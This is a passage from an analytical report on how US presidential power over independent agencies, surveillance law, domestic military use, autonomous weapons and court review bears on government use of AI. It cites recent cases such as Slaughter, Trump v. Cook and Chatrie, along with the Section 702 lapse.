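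Sotomayor accepted that accountability matters but argued that the Constitution protects other things too. Government also needs continuity and fair treatment, and an official who can be fired at any moment has a strong reason to please the president. Presidents already chose the chair, influenced the budget and could remove a commissioner who did the job badly. For more than 90 years, Congress had also given these agencies power on the understanding that no president would fully control them. She wrote that it is uncertain how to balance these needs, so she would have left the decision to Congress and the president, whom voters can replace.

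However, voters are a weak check on any single decision. They choose a president every four years based on many issues, including the economy and wars, so an FTC demand sent to one AI company is unlikely to decide an election. A president in a second term also cannot run again. And voters can only hold a president accountable for actions they know about. The majority's argument therefore works reasonably well for a public rule on chatbots, which companies and newspapers will read, but badly for a secret surveillance programme, where an independent reviewer may be the only person who can tell the public what the president is to blame for.

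### Why the Federal Reserve was different

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day, left one board independent. In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. It was the first such attempt in the bank's 111-year history. The Court voted 5–4 to let Cook stay while her lawsuit continues, because Trump had not given her notice of the evidence and a chance to answer it.

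Roberts wrote this opinion too, and only he and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. He distinguished the Federal Reserve by its history. In 1791 the first Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered to private shareholders, because the founders feared that politicians would manipulate the currency. A second bank followed in 1816. Roberts reasoned that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition, so its governors may keep their protection from removal without cause. He added that "cause" must mean something substantial, or a president could use any alleged misstep as a pretext for removing a governor over how they vote.

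That last worry applies equally to an FTC commissioner. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. The administration had not argued that the Federal Reserve's protection was unconstitutional. The same briefing suggests that courts may now ask whether an agency has a precedent from the founding era. An AI regulator would struggle to find one. Cook's position isn't secure either, because Trump can try to remove her again after a proper hearing. He promised "appropriate action immediately", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*.

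### What the FTC can demand of an AI company

The FTC's main statute forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices, a phrase broad enough to cover claims about a chatbot's safety or the data used to build a model, though the statute doesn't mention AI. The commission can order companies to answer detailed questions even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about cloud companies' investments in AI developers. In September 2025, when it had no Democratic commissioners left, it sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions to children.

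If the FTC suspects a violation, it can demand internal documents and testimony, as it did from OpenAI in 2023. It can require paperwork from a company that wants to buy another, and it decides how websites must obtain a parent's consent before collecting a child's data. It can also judge a case itself or go to court, where it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in September 2025. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures.

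The president now directs the work of independent agencies mainly through the threat of dismissal and a February 2025 executive order. The order makes the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on agency employees. It also requires independent agencies to send important draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that has reviewed other agencies' rules since 1981. Agency chairs must consult the White House on priorities, and the president's budget director can adjust how the agencies spend their money. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy.

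One early result was that the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, in December 2025. The commission had accused Rytr in 2024 of helping customers to produce fake reviews, and Rytr had accepted restrictions on the product. In July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the government to review FTC orders that burdened AI innovation, and the commission cited the plan when it cancelled Rytr's. Andrew Ferguson, the chair, had voted against the case in 2024, so he may have wanted to cancel the order anyway, and removal protection never restrained a president whose commissioners already agreed with the White House.

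A president could also use these powers to punish an AI developer for refusing a government request, although none of them lets the FTC order a developer to supply a model to the government. If a developer refused to allow surveillance of protesters with its model, for example, the FTC could question whether its safety claims are deceptive and hold up an acquisition. The SEC could examine its statements to investors, and energy regulators could delay the supply of power to its data centres. Each step might be legally defensible by itself, and the company would probably have to prove retaliation to get a court to stop them.

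In his concurring opinion in Slaughter, Justice Neil Gorsuch raised this danger for businesses in general. He noted that Congress had given independent agencies power to make rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law, perhaps because it thought no president would control them. The agencies still have those powers, and the president can now coordinate them. Gorsuch wrote that a firm out of favour might survive an investigation by one agency, but he questioned whether it could also survive a new rule from a second and a prosecution prompted by a third. He wants the courts to take back the legislative and judicial powers, and expects the president to hold both until they do.

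### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the independent agency closest to the executive's own use of AI. Congress set it up after the September 2001 attacks to examine how counterterrorism programmes affect privacy and civil liberties. It cannot write rules or stop a programme, but it is useful because its members and staff can read classified files and publish their conclusions. In 2014 the board found that the National Security Agency had no sound legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended the programme the next year.

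The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is supposed to have five members from both parties. In January 2025 Trump removed Democrats including Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and the chair was already due to leave. That left one Republican and no quorum, according to The Record. Staff could continue work that the board had already approved, but the board could not open or close inquiries.

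LeBlanc and Felten sued. The board's statute does not explicitly protect its members from removal (Nextgov/FCW, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025), but in May 2025 a judge ruled that a nonpartisan body of experts made no sense if the president could dismiss its members at will. The D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling on 1 July, and in October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided Slaughter. James was still arguing in November 2026 that the court should protect the board's independence (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, written for the Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute).

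The dismissed members can argue, as Slaughter could not, that their board lacks the powers the Supreme Court counted as executive, namely making rules, deciding cases in-house and filing lawsuits. Roberts also repeated an older suggestion that purely "investigative and informative" work may merely assist Congress. But the board sits inside the executive branch and advises the president, and its statute does not protect members from removal, so judges would have to infer that protection.

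AI makes this kind of reviewer more useful, because people will rarely find out that an intelligence agency has run a new model over messages it already held. A working board could ask which model the agency used, how often the model was wrong, and who acted on the results.

### How much oversight there was to lose

These agencies did little to restrain the government's use of AI before 2025. The FTC has no authority over the Pentagon or the FBI. Its AI cases were against companies, such as the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which it barred in 2023 from using facial recognition for five years. The Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in unsolicited robocalls in February 2024, weeks after someone used a fake of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters to stay home. The Federal Election Commission considered new rules on AI deepfakes that year and decided against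 them.

The privacy board did review government activity, but its work on AI was at an early stage and included a 2024 public forum on AI in counterterrorism. The main rules on how federal agencies could use AI came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order and the budget office, and the president already controlled both. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which he could have done regardless of what happened to Humphrey's Executor.

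The direct loss is therefore modest outside the privacy board. The bigger change is that AI companies now face one president instead of several regulators with some freedom to disagree. Before June 2026, Congress could also have created an AI commission with the power to write rules and punish violations, and protected its members from removal at will. After Slaughter, it probably cannot combine that power with that protection.

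### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service sets out several ways for Congress to respond. The most direct is to take back powers it has given to these agencies, or to abolish or reorganise them. But the president could veto such a law, and few presidents will sign a law that reduces their own authority. Taking powers from the FTC would also leave the public with less protection from AI companies.

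Congress could instead require a quorum before an agency acts. That would help restrain an overactive regulator, because the Senate could deny it a quorum by refusing to confirm new members. But applied to a watchdog, the same rule helps the president, who can disable the agency by firing its members, as happened to the privacy board.

Supermajority votes look more promising. Suppose the FTC needed four votes out of five to open a case. The president's party can hold only three seats, so at least one commissioner from outside it would have to agree. The president could fire the other party's commissioners, but could not then reach four votes. The rule would have to count all five seats, including vacant ones, because otherwise the two Republicans left at the FTC in June 2026 could have satisfied it alone. The rule would also slow ordinary enforcement, and a party that wanted no regulation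 of AI could block every case.

Under Slaughter, Congress may also still create independent bodies to help with its own work, so long as they don't enforce the law against private parties. A technical office within the legislative branch could inspect the government's AI systems and report its findings. The president could not dismiss its staff, but the office would depend on departments to hand over the records.

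Most of these changes require a new statute, and so in practice the president's consent. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees without either, by majority vote or by inaction. The law that lets presidents fill many vacant posts with acting officials generally excludes seats on independent commissions.

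## What the law lets the executive do with AI in surveillance and force

An "all lawful uses" contract term lets the government use a company's AI model for anything the law permits. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put such a term into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic wanted to keep its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, partly because it thought surveillance law had not kept up with AI.

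Anthropic was defending its own contract terms, but it was largely right about surveillance. American privacy law mostly controls how the government obtains information. It puts far fewer limits on what officials may infer from information they already hold, and AI has made those inferences much easier to draw. On force, Congress has strictly limited the use of soldiers as police, with one very large exception, and has passed almost no laws on autonomous weapons.

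### Phone records and the Fourth Amendment

Suppose an agency in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wants to predict who will organise protests outside immigration offices. It buys phone location data, links the data to tax and benefit records, and has a model rank the people it finds.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Police investigating a crime usually need a warrant to search, and a judge issues one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that collecting records from a business often doesn't count as a search. In United States v. Miller (1976), it held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips that the bank kept. In Smith v. Maryland (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person had dialled. Under this third-party doctrine, people who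 hand information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it on.

That rule became much harder to defend once phone companies held a record of nearly everyone's movements. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a week of location records from a phone company. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended the protection to shorter periods. Police investigating a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union had used a warrant to make Google identify phones within 150 metres of it. Google's records located each phone to within about 20 metres, roughly 720 times a day. The police obtained three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count, and that Chatrie had given it to Google voluntarily. Six justices held that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena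 Kagan wrote that people don't share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

The DHS agency therefore could not simply demand protesters' location histories from Google, but it could still ask for other records. Miller and Smith remain good law, as the law firm WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains, so the Constitution still largely does not protect bank records. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that the ruling might eventually cover a person's Amazon purchases, but no majority has gone that far.

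The Court has also not settled when police need a warrant for surveillance in public places. It distinguished Chatrie's case from a 1983 ruling that let police track a car on public roads with a radio beeper. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, ask whether police would need a warrant to identify everyone at a protest by facial recognition, or to follow people with drones. They think it would be illogical to protect people inside a church but not at its door, though they expect the question to matter for years. Federal and state police already use face-matching software from Clearview AI, which has more than 60 billion images by Rozenshtein's account.

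### Buying location data

The agency can buy location data instead of demanding it. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* traces how the data gets from a phone to the government. Some brokers pay app developers to include code that collects the phone's location. Others get it from the automated auctions that sell advertising space. An app offers the space to many advertisers at once, sometimes with the phone's coordinates, which even the losing bidders can keep. Brokers then combine the data and sell access to it.

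The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but it doesn't cover most data brokers. According to EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, other federal privacy laws cover particular sectors and generally don't regulate sales to agencies. Chatrie concerned a legal demand for data rather than a purchase, and Resch found no court that had squarely decided whether a purchase is also a search. ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, has argued that the data it buys raises no Fourth Amendment problem because each record carries an advertising ID and no phone number. Laperruque and Ringrose call this spurious. A phone that is at one house every night and one office every weekday isn't hard to match to its owner, especially with a model that can also search address records.

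Several agencies buy this kind of data:

- The FBI's director, Kash Patel, testified in March 2026 that the bureau buys commercial information in ways "consistent with the Constitution" (FedScoop (2026) reported the exchange). Senator Ron Wyden had asked about location data, but the FBI later pointed out that Patel's answer hadn't mentioned it, according to FedAgent's *FBI Resumes Buying Commercial Data Renewing Debate Over Warrantless Surveillance*. In 2023 Patel's predecessor had said the bureau no longer bought location data.
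- ICE recently bought access to the location records of hundreds of millions of people, according to the Brennan Center (2026).
- The Defense Department bought location data taken from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users worldwide, including Americans, the Brennan Center also reports.

Agencies have not always followed the few rules that apply. DHS's inspector general found that ICE, the Secret Service and the border agency CBP had bought phone location data without completing the privacy assessments required by statute. The general nominated in 2026 to lead the National Security Agency (NSA) would not commit to keeping its policy of not buying Americans' location data, according to *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance, Protect Americans' Rights* (Wyden, 2026).

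EPIC notes that the IRS, the tax agency, once bought location data on millions of phones to look for criminal suspects, without success. A model can now test far more patterns in the same data than a team of investigators could, so that failure offers less reassurance that a similar search would fail today.

The DHS agency in the example can therefore probably buy the data until a court or Congress decides otherwise. Chatrie makes that harder to justify. If two hours of location data is private when Google holds it, it is hard to see why two years of such data should have no constitutional protection when an agency buys it from a broker.

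### Joining it to government records

Next, the agency wants tax and benefit records. The main general rule is the Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after Watergate and revelations that the FBI had spied on domestic political groups. It forbids agencies to disclose a person's records without consent, but Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) explains that it has 12 exceptions. One lets employees of the same agency see records they need for their work. Another permits disclosure for a "routine use", which each agency defines for itself but which must be compatible with the reason the government collected the record. The Act also protects only citizens and permanent residents, which greatly reduces its value to the people immigration officers are looking for.

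In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove "information silos" so that they could find waste and fraud. The order gives officials chosen by the president or agency heads "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records" (quoted in ACLU, 2025). The ACLU, a civil liberties group, adds that an executive order cannot override the Privacy Act, as the order itself acknowledges. Brookings described reports that DOGE might be building a central database. It also described several lawsuits over DOGE's access to records, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE staff see Social Security records while one of those cases continued. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the government was combining facial recognition and social media scans with data from the IRS, Social Security and the agency that runs Medicare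 and Medicaid.

Tax records have much stronger protection because a separate statute makes them confidential and lists who may see them and why. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with ICE, relying on an exception for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. FedScoop reports that ICE asked for the addresses of nearly 1.3 million people and the IRS returned more than 47,000 matches. In February 2026 a judge found that the IRS had broken the law by sharing tens of thousands of taxpayers' data (Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026)).

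In September, a unanimous appeals court upheld a block on the IRS sharing taxpayer data with ICE (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). It ruled that the data-exchange procedure "indisputably contravenes" tax law, and criticised the IRS for processing records automatically without reviewing individual requests. In February, the same court had refused to restrict sharing under the agreement itself (Congressional Research Service, *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*). The government still argues in another appeal that the sharing is legal and that its challengers lack standing (Shaw, *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*).

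In the protest example, the agency isn't investigating a crime, so it cannot lawfully get the tax records. Benefit records are easier to get. The agency that holds them could publish a new routine use and argue that it is compatible with the purpose for which the records were collected. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog, doubts that Social Security or Medicaid data has any relation to deportation, and the data has even less to do with tracking protesters. But programmes have their own rules, some looser than tax law. In December 2025 a federal judge in California let immigration officials obtain basic Medicaid details such as addresses, but not health records.

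### Ranking people

Once the agency has the data, hardly any law governs how it ranks people. No general federal statute requires a warrant, court approval or public notice before an agency uses a model to score people. The Privacy Act bars agencies from keeping records of how people use their First Amendment rights, including the right to protest, with an exception for records relevant to authorised law enforcement. The agency would certainly claim that exception, perhaps by calling the project a study of threats to federal buildings.

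An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires agencies to test what it calls high-impact AI systems, assess their effects and provide human oversight. Agencies can waive these requirements, the memo excludes national security systems, and the president can withdraw it at any time.

Stricter rules apply when the agency acts on the ranking. Officers need probable cause to arrest someone, and the First Amendment forbids punishing people for peaceful protest. But a high score could also lead to a long search at the border or closer scrutiny of a visa application, both of which require much less justification. The person affected may never learn that a score was the reason.

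Parts of this example already exist in immigration enforcement. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir, a data analysis company, about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help it choose and track people for deportation. The news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 that another Palantir tool, ELITE, uses data including federal health department records to show officers possible targets on a map and give each person's address a confidence score. Immigration officers have legal authority to look for people who are in the country unlawfully, so these tools are easier to defend than a list of protesters. Technically, though, producing that list would take little more than a different query.

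### Section 702 after its expiry

The intelligence agencies also hold many messages that they did not have to buy. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let them compel American communications companies to help monitor foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submitted their procedures to a special court, which could approve them for up to a year. The targets had to be foreigners, but the surveillance also captures messages from Americans who write to them, as EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) notes. Officials can search these messages for a particular American without a warrant, subject to restrictions that are tightest for the FBI.

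Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, its first lapse since Congress enacted it in 2008. Talks on an extension had collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and loyalist, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies. The surveillance continues under annual procedures that the court approved in March and that remain valid until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Companies must still comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they don't (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026).

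If Congress does nothing, the government will then generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. But the president can also use executive orders. Much American spying abroad already takes place under one from 1981, without a court's approval. In June two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to draft another, "if necessary", to fill the gap that section 702 had left. In November senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew section 702 before the new Congress arrived, possibly through the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*).

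Much of the debate over renewal concerns whether officials should need a warrant to search the store for an American's messages. A warrant rule would close an important gap, but it is designed for searches in which an analyst types in a name. A model could instead scan every message and list people who seem to be organising against a government policy. It is unclear whether a warrant rule would apply if an American appeared on that list without anyone having searched for them.

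### Soldiers at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Soldiers therefore can't ordinarily arrest people or search their homes. The Act should still apply if the military automates this work, because the Army's armed drones are as much a part of the Army as its soldiers are.

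Automation could weaken the Act in other ways. It doesn't apply to civilian agencies, which could build their own drone fleets, or to National Guard troops under a governor's command. Judges have disagreed about what Guard troops may do once the president takes control of them. Other statutes let the military lend equipment to civilian police and share information it collects during normal operations. If a Pentagon model recognised a wanted person in footage from a training flight, the department could probably tell the police. With enough drones and good enough models, the military could do much police work without a soldier making an arrest. The Act is also a criminal law, so the Justice Department would have to prosecute the officials who broke it, which has almost never happened.

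The large exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws dating back to 1792. It lets the president send troops when a state asks for help against an uprising. The president may also send them over a state's objections if rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or if violence deprives people of constitutional rights that the state fails to protect. The president must first order the people involved to disperse but doesn't need a vote in Congress, and the Act sets no time limit. In 1827 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a related law, that the president alone decides whether the emergency exists.

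Presidents have sometimes used this power to protect people whom state governments would not. In 1957 President Eisenhower used it to send troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, where the governor was keeping Black students out of a white school. A narrower law would have to allow for such cases. But the Act relies heavily on the president's own view of the facts, and Rozenshtein points out that the president's AI systems may soon assess threats. A president might send troops because he believes a model's forecast of widespread violence, or might use the forecast as a pretext.

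### Autonomous weapons and the use of AI in combat

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It says commanders and operators must be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, so an officer could choose an area, a period and a type of vehicle to attack, then leave the weapon to find the vehicles itself. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

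Forethought points out that the department can rescind the directive at any time. A law passed in December 2023 requires it to tell congressional committees about any change, but only within 30 days after making it. The laws of war would still apply if the directive were rescinded. Commanders may not deliberately attack civilians or use weapons that cannot distinguish them from soldiers. But those laws don't require a human to make each decision, so "all lawful uses" could include weapons that select and kill people on their own.

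The military's documented uses of frontier AI fall mostly outside the directive. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Claude was reportedly used in the Maduro raid and in the fighting with Iran, both in 2026. A model that suggests targets to an officer doesn't need the directive's special review because it is not a weapon. This holds even if the officer has only seconds to consider each suggestion.

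Outsiders can't easily tell how much the officers in those operations relied on the model. According to the court's findings, Anthropic does not directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. A monitor in Claude Gov records a risk score for each request, but it cannot stop anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

### What an emergency declaration unlocks

The president can use some powers only during a national emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president declares one, names the statutes to be used and informs Congress. The Act doesn't define an emergency. Each declaration lasts a year, but the president can renew it indefinitely. Congress usually needs enough votes to override a veto to end one. Rozenshtein counted more than 40 emergencies in force in October 2025, including one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

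Declaring a national emergency gives the president powers under more than a hundred statutes. One of the most important is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest in response to a threat from abroad. Its wording is broad, but the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that it doesn't authorise tariffs. The Communications Act lets the president take over or close radio stations in an emergency, and wire communications in a war or under threat of one. Lawyers disagree about whether that includes the internet.

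Declaring an emergency doesn't suspend the Fourth Amendment or the Posse Comitatus Act, and it wouldn't let the DHS agency open tax records. The greater danger may be that temporary systems become permanent. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign power using AI to attack the electricity grid. Within hours the president declares an emergency, and the government starts using AI models to monitor network traffic and screen financial transactions. The attack is over in 48 hours, but nobody switches the models off. His scenario assumes that officials would find legal authority for all of this. That is uncertain, but they would have many statutes to try.

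### Is the existing law enough?

The government has a reasonable case that existing law is adequate. An illegal search is illegal whether a detective or a model conducts it, and Congress doesn't need to rewrite every statute when technology improves. Advertisers and foreign governments can buy location data, so forbidding only the FBI to use it may seem odd. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, defends the purchases as fair game. Restrictions on surveillance can also do serious harm. Glenn Gerstell, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse of section 702 was not "a horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could avoid.

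The IRS case partly supports this view, because a clear statute from the 1970s was enough for judges to stop a new automated system. But they stopped it only after ICE had received tens of thousands of addresses, and no comparable statute covers location data from brokers. The comparison with advertisers is also weaker than it looks, because the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people.

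Several bills would fill parts of the gap. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying Americans' sensitive information from data brokers, according to EPIC (2026). The Government Surveillance Reform Act, one of three bills introduced in 2026 that would renew section 702 with major changes, would also restrict such purchases, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*. These bills would do more to control what the government collects than what its models may infer. To control inference, Forethought proposes making logs of government AI use federal records and having software report suspicious activity to a court or congressional committee.

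For the use of force, Forethought wants Congress to consider limits on how many autonomous weapons one person can command and technical barriers to using them in certain places, in addition to approval by several officials. It prefers rules that do little to reduce military capability. A ban on operating armed autonomous weapons inside the United States might qualify, since commanders could still use them against a foreign army.

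## How courts limit the executive, and where they defer

Suppose the DHS agency in the earlier example has finished ranking likely protest organisers, and a woman near the top of the list wants a judge to shut the system down. She has to show that the system harmed her, find a court with the power to hear her claim, and get an order before the agency acts on the list. The order must then survive an appeal, perhaps to the Supreme Court, and the agency has to obey it. Secrecy and speed make nearly every stage harder for her, but secrecy is the bigger obstacle because it may prevent her from showing that she was harmed.

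### What the president may do without Congress

If a judge does reach the substance of her case, they will probably start with Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). When steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued at once. Less than two months after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled for them 6–3, and Truman gave the mills back.

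Courts still use the three categories that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion:

1. Congress has authorised the action. The president's power is then at its greatest. Immigration officers who use a model to find people who have overstayed visas are probably here.
2. Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the answer depends heavily on circumstances. Much of the protest list belongs here.
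3. Congress has forbidden it, expressly or by implication. The president can then win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Taking confidential tax records for the list would fall here.

Jackson put Truman's seizure in the third category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with such strikes and had declined to let presidents seize the plants.

Congress has passed so few laws about AI that many government uses of it fall into Jackson's second category, where he gave judges the least guidance. Congress's silence can even help a president. In Dames & Moore v. Regan (1981), the Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. An agency that openly uses a model for years without objection from Congress could likewise argue that Congress has accepted the practice.

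The Supreme Court's ruling on emergency tariffs shows that courts can still limit what a president does after declaring an emergency. President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs on most of the world under a 1977 law that lets presidents "regulate" imports. In Learning Resources v. Trump (February 2026), the Court held 6–3 that the law doesn't authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion, and Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented. The importers could prove their injury with customs bills, and the government admitted that the president had no peacetime power of his own to impose tariffs. But the case took most of a year, during which the government collected more than $100 billion, and Trump announced new tariffs under a different law the day of the ruling.

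### Getting into court

The woman on the protest list has no bill to show a judge. The same problem defeated the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who challenged section 702, the law on monitoring foreigners abroad, in Clapper v. Amnesty International USA (2013). They often spoke to people overseas whom the government might well be watching, and some had started flying abroad to talk in person.

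The Court dismissed their case 5–4 for lack of standing. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that theirs depended on a chain of guesses. For them to be harmed, the government would have to target their contacts, choose section 702 over its other powers, get a special court's approval, intercept messages and catch the plaintiffs' own among them. The cost of the flights didn't give them standing either, because people can't create it by spending money to avoid a harm they only suspect.

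Four months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents describing the agency's surveillance, including an order requiring a Verizon company to hand over its customers' call records. The ACLU was a customer, so unlike the Clapper plaintiffs, it could prove that the government had its records. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the programme was illegal.

An older case, Laird v. Tatum (1972), is closer to the protest list. The Court ruled 5–4 that a challenge to the Army's files on civilian political activity could not go forward. The plaintiffs said the files discouraged people from protesting, but the Court required a more specific injury. The woman would therefore have a stronger case if she could show that her ranking led to a specific harm, such as a four-hour search at the border, though the agency could give another reason for the search. AI may help her because, if a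 model scans everyone, she no longer has to prove that an official picked her out. She still has to prove that the system exists and covers her.

A plaintiff also needs a court with jurisdiction, meaning legal power over that kind of claim, and the administration has won several cases on this ground. In April 2025 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to lift an order by a judge in Washington, D.C., that barred the deportation of Venezuelans under a 1798 wartime law, ruling that the men should have sued in the district where the government held them. All nine justices agreed that the men had a right to notice and a chance to object. In other cases, jurisdictional limits rule out almost any review. Courts generally won't examine a consular officer's refusal of a visa, so an applicant abroad has little hope of challenging a refusal that an AI model recommended.

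### Secret evidence and the double black box

Even a plaintiff with standing can lose if the government invokes the state secrets privilege. To do so, the head of a department formally tells the judge that disclosing certain evidence would endanger national security. The judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger of that, sometimes without seeing the evidence. If the judge accepts the claim, the plaintiff has to proceed without the evidence, and if the case can't continue without exposing secrets, the judge dismisses it.

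The Supreme Court set out this procedure in United States v. Reynolds (1953). Three widows had sued over the crash of a bomber that was testing secret equipment, and the Air Force refused to produce its accident report. The Court ruled 6–3 for the government without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment.

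The state secrets privilege can end a lawsuit even after the plaintiff wins on standing. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, sued the NSA for copying its internet traffic. In 2021 an appeals court agreed that Wikimedia had enough evidence of copying to go to trial, but ended the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing how the surveillance worked.

Ashley Deeks uses the term "double black box" for official secrecy surrounding an AI model that is itself hard to understand. A judge might get past the secrecy by reading the classified file on the protest list in private, but the file may not explain why the model ranked the woman third, and perhaps nobody at the agency knows. Writing for Just Security, Deeks expects courts, Congress and inspectors general to find it increasingly hard to check such decisions. Rozenshtein adds that courts have no framework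 for judging a military decision made by an algorithm.

The opacity of AI models may be less of an obstacle for courts than it sounds. In Florida v. Harris (2013), the Supreme Court considered when police may rely on a drug-sniffing dog. Nobody can explain what a dog smells, so the justices looked at the dog's training and its results in controlled tests, and said that the defendant must have a chance to dispute them. A judge could likewise ask how often a model is wrong and what data it used. But if that information is secret, the plaintiff can't dispute it, and government secrecy is again the main problem.

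Judges depend on what government lawyers tell them. Under a doctrine called the presumption of regularity, they normally assume that officials have acted properly and given their real reasons. Many judges have stopped assuming this. Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui wrote that high deference had given way to "trust, but verify." Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2025, since updated) lists 90 cases since January 2025 in which courts distrusted information from the government.

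A judge can order officials to stop using a database, but making sure that no copies exist is much harder. In June 2025, the Supreme Court let DOGE staff see Social Security records, over the dissent of its three liberal justices. In January 2026, the Justice Department admitted to the trial judge that some of the government's earlier statements had been wrong, and that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server the Social Security Administration hadn't approved.

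### Interim relief after Trump v. CASA

Because a full trial can take years, plaintiffs usually ask for a preliminary injunction. They have to show that they will probably win, that they will otherwise suffer harm a later judgment can't repair, and that an injunction is fair and in the public interest. Until 2025, judges who granted these injunctions often blocked a policy nationwide.

Trump v. CASA (June 2025) largely ended nationwide injunctions. Three judges had used them to block Trump's order limiting birthright citizenship. Without deciding whether the order was legal, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress had probably never given courts the power to protect people who aren't part of the case. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cases Upend Supreme Court Summer as New Term Looms* quotes Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson calling the decision an "existential threat to the rule of law" and Justice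 Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote it, accusing Jackson of "embracing an imperial judiciary".

Plaintiffs can still get broad orders through class actions, in which a few people sue for everyone in the same position, or through suits brought by states. Lower courts have continued to use both routes to block policies widely, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's historic year of Supreme Court victories*.

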